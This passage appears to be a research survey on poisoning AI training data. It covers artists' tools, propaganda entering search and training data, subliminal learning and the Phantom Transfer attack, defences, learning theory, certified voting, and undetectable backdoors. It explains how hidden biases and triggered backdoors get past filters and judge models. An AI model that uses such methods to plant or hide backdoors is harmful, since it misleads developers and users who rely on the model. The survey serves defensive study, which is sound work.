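Some people poison training data openly, in protest. Many are artists who object to image generators training on their work without permission. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that alters a picture very slightly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Its makers sent treated artwork to a commercial service that imitates styles, and artists judged that the protection had worked in more than 92% of cases. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a more aggressive tool, meant to spoil the images a model produces for a particular prompt. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 100 treated images can do this to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, and that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

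The protection may not last. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular tools meant to prevent style imitation and found that simple, freely available methods, such as enlarging the image with software, could bypass all of them. The makers of Glaze had reported that their protection survived enlarging, so the result seems to depend a good deal on how the imitator enlarges the image.

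All of this evidence comes from researchers' own experiments or from a service that trains on a few uploaded pictures, so it doesn't show that Nightshade has damaged any image generator trained on the open web. The tools only work if someone trains on the pictures, so live web search is not involved. Nightshade's makers hoped it would push developers towards paying for licensed images, and a credible threat may be enough to do that.

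Poison Fountain applies the idea to text and code. Futurism covered its launch in January 2026 and cited a source who said its members work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates a new piece of faulty text or code each time. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pieces and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic.

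They then searched Common Crawl's archives from the first half of 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, ten of code and four of text. All ten pieces of code would pass the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for code, and so would 93.6% of the larger sample, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories rather than web pages, so it would not pick up these ten from Common Crawl. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the sampled text would survive filtering, depending on the pipeline.

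Fourteen is probably an undercount, because the researchers could check only web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect. The researchers did not test whether chatbots repeat the output after a live search. They also did not train a model on it, so its effect on trained models is unknown. That effect is probably small, since the errors are unrelated and share no trigger, and 14 such documents among billions would barely change a model.

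The same researchers traced one case into a published dataset. Nepenthes is a program that wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of meaningless machine-generated pages. Two Common Crawl archives from 2025 contained 36 pages from one such maze. The researchers searched the more than 443 million documents in the matching parts of FineWeb, a widely used training set, and found one of the 36. This is about what they expected, because 3% of the archived maze pages had passed their copy of FineWeb's filters. Although this is only a single page of useless text, the agreement gives some support to estimates like the one for comments, which also rest on simulated filtering.

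### Propaganda in search results and in training data

A chatbot can also pick up planted text without being trained on it. Many chatbots are connected to a search engine and receive the text of web pages along with the user's question. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who put up a page of lies about his talent for eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating them less than 24 hours later. Training takes far longer than that, so despite the article's title, the chatbots almost certainly got the claims from live search. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the search engine's AI summary included the claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group devoted to misleading AI had been spreading a story of that kind. Curating training data doesn't prevent this, but an operator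 can block the offending site immediately.

Reports about the Pravda network often mix up the two routes. The network is made up of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls the tactic "LLM grooming" and says the network may be targeting AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's claims a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to training data.

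A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, came to a different conclusion. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. Nearly all of these references came in reply to very specific questions that reliable outlets had not covered, so there was little else for the search to find. The audit also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. The audit is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training, because a model could absorb a claim in training and repeat it without linking to anything.

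*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks at training data directly. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The researchers could not test whether these pages had affected a model, because the large base model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text written before 2024, and most of the network's articles were published later.

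DFRLab tested older material instead. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, but a model that can recite an article may still call it false. The same method recovered nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that Meta's filters may have kept them out. That is possible, but models don't memorise most of what they train on, so the test can't show whether the pages were filtered out. Most pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, reached the archive without their content, for the same reason that advertisements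 do.

The best evidence that state-controlled text changes models through training comes from ordinary news media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained an open 13-billion-parameter model further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Because this text was concentrated at the end of training, it probably had a stronger effect than it would have had mixed into a whole corpus.

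Commercial models show a matching pattern. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters who did not know each answer's original language found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since other Chinese writing may also be more favourable, for instance because its authors censor themselves. The risk is probably greatest in languages with little text online. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

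*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes excluding the Pravda network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, from the model's training data and filtering Russian-language pages on politically sensitive topics more strictly. Blocking known outlets takes little effort, but it misses a lot of propaganda. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives.

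## Can filters catch poison that looks like ordinary text?

Filters work only if a person or a model can tell a bad document from a good one. The coders who marked Russian narratives in search results could recognise them by reading, and a mechanic could recognise the bad advice about brake pads. But researchers have now made training data that changes a model's preferences even though the text shows no visible sign of them.

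### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on these lists, without mentioning cats. Students trained this way can express a much stronger preference for the teacher's animal. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers naming it rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions, and higher still under some other instructions.

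Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified version of their argument supposes that the teacher's internal numbers differ from the student's by a small change d. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the internal numbers. Training the student to copy the teacher's output shifts the student's numbers in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between that shift and d is

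d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so copying never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The subject of the prompt doesn't matter. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, put the theorem in the same terms: one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs brings the student nearer to it.

The theorem doesn't quite fit the cat experiment, since real training takes many steps and the teacher differs from the student only in its instructions. But starting from the same model seems to matter, because the effect fell to nearly zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's lists. According to Nature Asia, they consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

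Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model biased toward dolphins faithfully paraphrased other text. Student models trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to the preference, and 18.1 points more often when the text contradicted it.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to it. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Under the default instructions, students named wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when the team trained the whole model. At rank 32, the rate also fell to 12.9% when the test left out the standing instructions used in training. Nief and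 colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which is probably too strong, because Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, produced the effect without LoRA. They trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers, and the effect appeared even in models that had not shown it before.

### A bias that crosses between models

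An attack that requires the victim's exact starting model is hard to carry out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, first posted in February 2026 and since revised) removed that requirement by replacing the number lists with ordinary questions and answers.

The researchers took the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public dataset for training assistants, and had a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, write new answers. They instructed the teacher to love a target and to use as few words as possible. The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the UK. Next, they gave GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and dropped any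 answer it rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching brevity. For instance, the teacher instructed to love the UK answered "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is.

The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The team asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite" country, religion, president or leader, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on short answers from an unbiased teacher named the target 0.25% of the time on average. The average was 51% for students trained on poisoned data from Gemma and 37% for those trained on poisoned data from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time after training on Gemma's answers, although the two models come from different companies.

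Nobody has established how this works. The team suggests that models learn common associations in pretraining between subjects and subtle habits of wording, so one model can pick up what another expresses. A reader of an earlier post about the work, *subliminal learning across models*, objected to the name because, on this view, the students are generalising from faint hints in the text, which is less mysterious than learning from numbers.

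One result fits neither account well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces a preference for tigers, passed on through paraphrases, to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Draganov and colleagues shifted a teacher model's activity along such a direction and did not filter its answers. The teacher openly praised the target, yet most student models trained on its answers named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time.

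### Eleven defences

The team ran six defences on Gemma's data for all four targets and all four students. One of the defences was a control that removed answers at random.

| Defence | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Remove a random tenth of the answers | 56% |
| Remove answers with words that are unusually common compared with the original Alpaca | 52% |
| The same, compared with clean answers from the same teacher | 53% |
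| A judge model works out suspicious themes and removes answers that match | 53% |
| A judge model that knows the target and the method removes suspect answers | 48% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 36% |

Removing answers at random moved the average by five points, so the informed judge's three-point change could easily be chance. The judge removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the answers, depending on the target. One removed answer listed things people forget to buy for a party, including "bin liners", a British phrase that the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Paraphrasing was the only one of the six that clearly weakened the attack, but GPT-4.1 Mini named the UK slightly more often after paraphrasing (52%) than before (46%).

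The informed judge was again GPT-5.1-mini, so it was looking for poison in answers that the same model had already passed. This makes the test severe, but a sensible attacker would also screen their poison against any filter they could get hold of.

The team tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini, which named the targets 63% of the time with no defence. Four of them convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for odd clusters or outliers. With these defences, the attacks still succeeded between 50% and 63% of the time on average. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the same poisons it had to find. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three still succeeded 34%, 36% and 56% of the time. It was right at most 40% of the time when sorting answers into clean text and the four poisons, compared with 20% for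 random guessing.

The same kinds of filter do stop more ordinary attacks. Without inside knowledge, the word count and the judge each found every example containing the trigger "BadMagick". The informed judge found every example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler and in another poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes. The informed word count caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the ones about Israeli dishes. A GPT-5 judge with the attacker's codebook separated 1,035 coded messages from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake. In all of these attacks, each bad example contains something a well-informed reader can identify.

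### How far the result reaches

In the main experiments, the biased teacher wrote every answer. A developer who buys a whole dataset from one supplier, or generates it with one model, could face the same situation, but one who assembles data from many sources would not.

Diluting the poison with clean data seems to help. Using Catholicism as the target and Gemma as the student, the team found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The share of poison therefore mattered more than the number of poisoned answers, unlike with the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But Draganov and colleagues point out that dilution requires a large supply of clean data that the developer has reason to trust.

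The kind of prompt also mattered. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open prompts. A dataset of sums and factual questions would probably transmit the poison poorly.

The attack also fails for some targets. The team tried 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma. In the largest, the student's rate of naming the figure rose by more than ten points for only ten of them, including Marie Curie, Nelson Mandela and Neil Armstrong. It did not rise at all for Pablo Picasso, George Orwell or Al Capone. Figures the model already favoured tended to be easier to promote, but the tendency was weak. GPT-4.1 failed to produce a working dataset in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it would not take on the role.

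A version of the attack with a trigger worked on a dataset of 50,000 examples, half of them clean. The student models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this bias. Training models to favour Reagan when the question mentioned Catholicism worked much less well.

All of this was fine-tuning, and *Phantom Transfer* includes no test of the attack in pretraining.

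### Indirect poison in pretraining

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, did hide poison in pretraining data, by a different method. They wanted a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response when that exchange appeared nowhere in the training data. Both were strings of random tokens. Every training text pushes a model's internal numbers in some direction, called the gradient. The team computed the gradient g_secret that the secret exchange would have produced, then searched for other text whose gradient g_poison pointed the same way, by maximising

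cos(g_secret, g_poison)

which equals one when the directions are identical. They scattered the resulting text through 5 to 10 billion training tokens, of which it made up less than 0.005%, and trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The largest model ranked the secret tokens among its likeliest continuations so often that the odds of an unpoisoned model doing so were about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Its benchmark scores hardly changed.

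Bouaziz and colleagues meant this as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody had trained on their data. An attacker could use it to get past a filter that searches for the unwanted statement, because the poison doesn't contain that statement. However, the attacker would need to know how the victim's model splits text into tokens. The poison also reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality, so a tool built to remove useless text would have stopped a malicious source in this case. The team expects that further work could make the poison less conspicuous.

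### Looking at the whole dataset

Phantom Transfer leaves no such jumble, but a bias too faint to detect in one answer may show up in the average of thousands. Suppose a teacher model's love of the UK shifts some feature of its wording by 2% of that feature's standard deviation across answers. Averaging 52,000 answers divides the random variation by √52,000, or about 228, which makes the shift about 4.6 times as large as the remaining noise. If only a tenth of the answers came from the biased teacher, the average shift would be less than half the noise, so diluting the poison makes it harder to detect as well as weaker.

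Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tested this idea on datasets of the same kind. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. Then they listed the 20 topics closest to that average. When the clean answers came from the same model as the poison, the list contained something related to the hidden target in 97% of cases, and it wrongly pointed to another target in 7%. A real defender would probably have to use clean answers from other models, and with those the figures were 57% and 11%. The method identifies a topic but doesn't show whether the data favours or attacks it, and it was tested only on datasets that were wholly poisoned.

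Hu, Koyejo and Potts looked instead for the instructions that best explain a dataset. If a teacher with instructions s* wrote the answers, the expected loss of the same model under other instructions s is

loss(s) = constant + KL(s*, s)

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of instructions put the model's predictions. It is zero when they agree, so in theory the true instructions give the lowest loss. The search for them is difficult, but the method named the teacher's favourite animal from number lists in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked on mixtures with unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed the student. That is the most encouraging result so far on partly poisoned data, though the search ran on the same model that had written the lists.

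Tracing a trait back to particular examples has worked less well. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each number list had contributed to a student model's favourite animal. On one Qwen model, the scores identified the responsible lists well for dogs and less well for elephants. On an Olmo model, scores for whole lists were almost useless except for dogs. Ignoring individual tokens generally worked better than dropping whole lists, so the signal seems to be in a few tokens spread across many examples. The method also requires the defender to know which trait to look for. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the hidden preference also left traces in the gradients, but the researchers doubted that they could have interpreted them without already knowing what the preference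 was.

### Provenance and checks on the finished model

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on filtering alone against attacks like theirs. They recommend also tracking where data came from and auditing both whole datasets and the trained model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* likewise suggests tracking the data's origins and testing the model that generated the data.

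Provenance helps here because the warning sign lies in how the text was produced. It can also make other checks possible. Egan and colleagues fine-tune a model separately on several datasets from one teacher and isolate the change that all of them cause. This reveals a shared trait without anyone having to guess it first, but it only works if the developer knows which datasets came from that teacher. A record that names only the model would not be enough, because in most of these experiments the bias came from the teacher's instructions, and testing the same model without them would have revealed nothing wrong. Even an honest supplier might not know about a bias if their model had picked it up from someone else's data.

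Checks on the finished model had mixed results. When the team directly questioned students with the plain pro-Reagan bias, another model judged that "something is off" in every evaluation, but it reached the same verdict on the unpoisoned model 30% of the time. An automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model barely distinguished the poisoned students from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on students that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan, since an auditor has no particular reason to mention him.

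## What can be guaranteed when some sources cannot be trusted?

Experiments can test a defence only against attacks that somebody has thought of, but a theorem can give a guarantee against every attack of a given kind, as long as its assumptions hold. Most of the relevant theorems are about classifiers, which give each input one of a few labels, and they only partly apply to models that write text.

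### Random errors and hostile ones

In the standard setting, a learner sees examples with yes-or-no labels and has to find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a careless teacher who reverses each label with probability η, independently of everything else. If a candidate rule differs from the true rule on a fraction d of examples, it disagrees with the teacher's labels at the rate

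d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

As long as η is below one half, the true rule has the lowest rate of disagreement with the labels, η. The learner can therefore choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, provided there are enough examples to distinguish η from η + ε(1 − 2η). Distinguishing two rates that differ by g takes roughly 1/g² examples, so the noise multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)².

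| Share of wrong labels | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | No amount is enough |

This is good news about incompetent sources, but it depends heavily on their errors being independent. Angluin and Laird give an example in which they are not. Suppose 90% of examples are of a common question and 10% are of a rare one, and the right answer to both is yes. The teacher gets the common question wrong 48% of the time and the rare one 60% of the time. Only 49.2% of all labels are wrong, but a rule that answers no to just the rare question contradicts 47.2% of them, so the learner chooses it over the correct rule. Mistakes on the web are often not independent either, because people copy them from each other. If most pages about squeaking brakes recommend oil, collecting more pages won't correct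 the mistake.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assumed that errors come from an adversary rather than from carelessness. Each example has probability β of being made up by the adversary, who knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, this limit on β is about 9%.

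A simplified version of the proof uses a single question that makes up a fraction ε of the honest examples. The adversary uses every made-up example to give the wrong answer to that question. The right answer then appears at the rate (1 − β)ε and the wrong one at the rate β. When these rates are equal, at β = ε/(1 + ε), the data look the same whichever answer is true. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess produces an error of ε. More data or computing power makes no difference. Kearns and Li also showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if β is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take impractically long. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the share of hostile examples as essentially a floor on the error in several models of this kind.

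The two results differ so much because random errors are spread across every subject, while an adversary can concentrate errors on one. If a subject makes up a millionth of a corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens, about 15 million hostile tokens would equal the amount honest sources have written about it. Triggers are an even worse problem, because both theorems measure error on ordinary examples, which almost never contain the trigger. A model could therefore meet any error target and still misbehave every time the trigger appears.

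Some recent theory deals with text directly. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a game in which an adversary supplies strings from an unknown language, which serve as training data, and an algorithm must eventually produce only new, correct strings. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) proves that an algorithm can do this for every countable collection of possible languages if and only if the share of bad examples shrinks to zero. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does no lasting harm in this game, although the theorem doesn't limit how long the algorithm may take to succeed. In real models, a few hundred bad documents were enough to plant a backdoor. This is compatible with the theorem because the algorithm in the game chooses what to write, whereas an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can put it in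 the model's prompt.

### A small trusted sample

When half the data is bad, an adversary can make it a mirror image of the good half, so that no one can tell from the data which half is good. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, found two ways around this problem. They assumed that a fraction α of the data, possibly much less than half, comes from the distribution of interest, and assumed nothing about the rest.

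One way is to let the algorithm return a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. This is possible because bad data that resembles the good data can shift the answer only slightly, and the algorithm can separate bad data that looks different into its own cluster. The other way is to add a small verified sample. The algorithm uses the verified examples to pick the right answer from the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

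This guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy. The error in estimating an average is about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the fraction of good data and σ is a bound on the spread of that data. With 10% good data, the error is about 3.2σ. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the short lists of candidate estimates from earlier algorithms all had low accuracy, which also limited what a learner with a few verified examples could achieve.

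These guarantees don't extend to training a language model, because they require convex loss functions, which roughly means functions with a single valley, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. The reassuring part of the argument also fails in practice, since the poison in *Phantom Transfer* looked much like ordinary data and still had a large effect. The quality classifier of Li and colleagues also compares data with chosen examples, but without any guarantee.

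Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used a trusted sample to judge whole sources, such as laboratories, websites or groups of paid workers. For each source i, they calculate a discrepancy dᵢ, the largest gap that any model in the permitted class shows between its average loss on that source and its average loss on the trusted sample. They then choose weights αᵢ, which add up to one, to minimise

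Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted sample, and the second favours using a lot of data. If λ is very large, every source gets a weight in proportion to its size. If λ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the source most like the trusted sample. The method doesn't assume that most sources are honest. In their experiments it did better than training on everything and better than training on the trusted sample alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried.

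The method works best against a source that is bad throughout. Suppose a fraction f of a source's examples are poison and the rest match the trusted data. The discrepancy is then at most fM, where M is the largest possible loss on one example. For a site with 250 poisoned pages among a million, that is 0.00025M. The average loss over a trusted sample of 10,000 pages can have a random error of 0.005M, twenty times as much, which would hide the effect of the poison. A careful attacker would therefore supply mostly good text. Computing the discrepancy exactly is also infeasible for large neural networks, because it requires searching over every possible setting of the network's weights.

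### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a guarantee that works with neural networks and doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison. The method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups, using a fixed calculation on the content of that example alone.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Have all k models vote on each new input, and return the most popular answer.

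Each inserted or deleted example belongs to only one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead is L votes, no set of up to about L/2 insertions or deletions can have changed the answer. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which documents are in the set.

Levine and Feizi tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and certified.

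| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On the easy task, a model trained on only 20 digits is right half the time, and 3,000 such models together are nearly always right. On the harder task, the models become so poor that adding more weakens the guarantee.

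Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a simple backdoor. A guarantee against that many requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 15.1 trillion tokens between 500 models would leave about 30 billion each, enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. If the leading answer typically got 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the developer would need 1,000 models with half as much data each. Accuracy would fall most on rare knowledge, because a fact that appears in only 100 documents can reach at most 100 of the models, and the rest would vote without having been trained on it.

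A better algorithm than voting may not help much. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

The usual certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the details of the networks to calculate the exact worst case when an attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi had already found that trusting the CIFAR-10 photographs and doubting only the labels raised the certificate from 9 changes to 392. In pretraining, the labels can't be doubted separately, because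 the text is both the input and the label.

The vote also gives some protection against triggers, because the models vote on the actual prompt, including any trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But the guarantee also requires that each document affect only one model. If the developer first removes near-duplicates from the whole corpus, an inserted page can cause an older page to be removed from another group, and so affect two models.

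### Votes on text

Voting is harder when the answer is a paragraph, because a poisoned word early on changes the context for every later word, and models that write whole answers separately will rarely produce two that match. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next. They certify both stability, meaning that the attacker can't change any token, and validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. For example, validity could guarantee that an attacker can't make a reply about cleaning a counter recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, even if the attacker can change its first word from "You" to "To".

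In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter model on each group. When the copies voted, they chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool. On a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

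This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate portions of a dataset of better and worse answers. With a plain vote among the models, only about the first six tokens of an answer, on average, were guaranteed to stay the same if one training example was changed. With nine changed examples, the average was less than one token. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer covered more text: 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example, and eight or nine tokens with nine.

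Voting worked better in practice than these figures suggest. When an attack poisoned 10% of the same dataset, far more than a vote among 20 models could be certified to withstand, voting reduced the attack's success rate in every case, in one from 48.9% to 5.7%. Even so, Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem for text.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The defences so far assume that the developer does the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals secretly, for instance by telling customers which last digits to use in the amount they request.

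In one construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who sent a message. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever decision the company wants. Without the secret key, finding an application on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The construction works with any model, but it assumes that the bank can only submit applications and cannot inspect the model itself.

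The other construction withstands full inspection of the model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training method correctly on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the random numbers that the method starts from. Telling the resulting model from an honest one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers one simple machine-learning method, and a similar proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Neither covers the way developers train language models. Even so, the proof shows that clean data does not guarantee a clean model in general, since the data here were clean. Developers who use someone else's model to write or filter training text face this risk.

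Someone who can only plant documents has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poison can't hide a backdoor in this way if the secret rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A model that acquires the backdoor has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too.

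Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret calculation with all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

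But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. It found good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but usually not when it combined ten. The search used the attacker's chosen response as its target, which a real defender may not know. The theorem also does not cover poison that an attacker has optimised to suit the secret rule, so it gives no assurance against texts like those that Bouaziz and colleagues built to match a secret exchange.

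### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers as on a clock face, where the count returns to zero at some number n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. At least one of these three answers is wrong at most 45% of the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. The method doesn't rely on the program adding x and y directly, so an error on that input does no harm.

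The team extends this to models that predict a number from n measurements when the true relationship is close to a straight line. The defender gets a prediction for a suspicious input by picking two random points on a line through it, running the model on them, and extrapolating from the results. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of any backdoor, because a model that passed an ordinary accuracy test must be accurate on most random points. The basic method needs no new training data, but it can magnify small errors roughly n times. Related methods work when the true relationship is close to a polynomial or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs.

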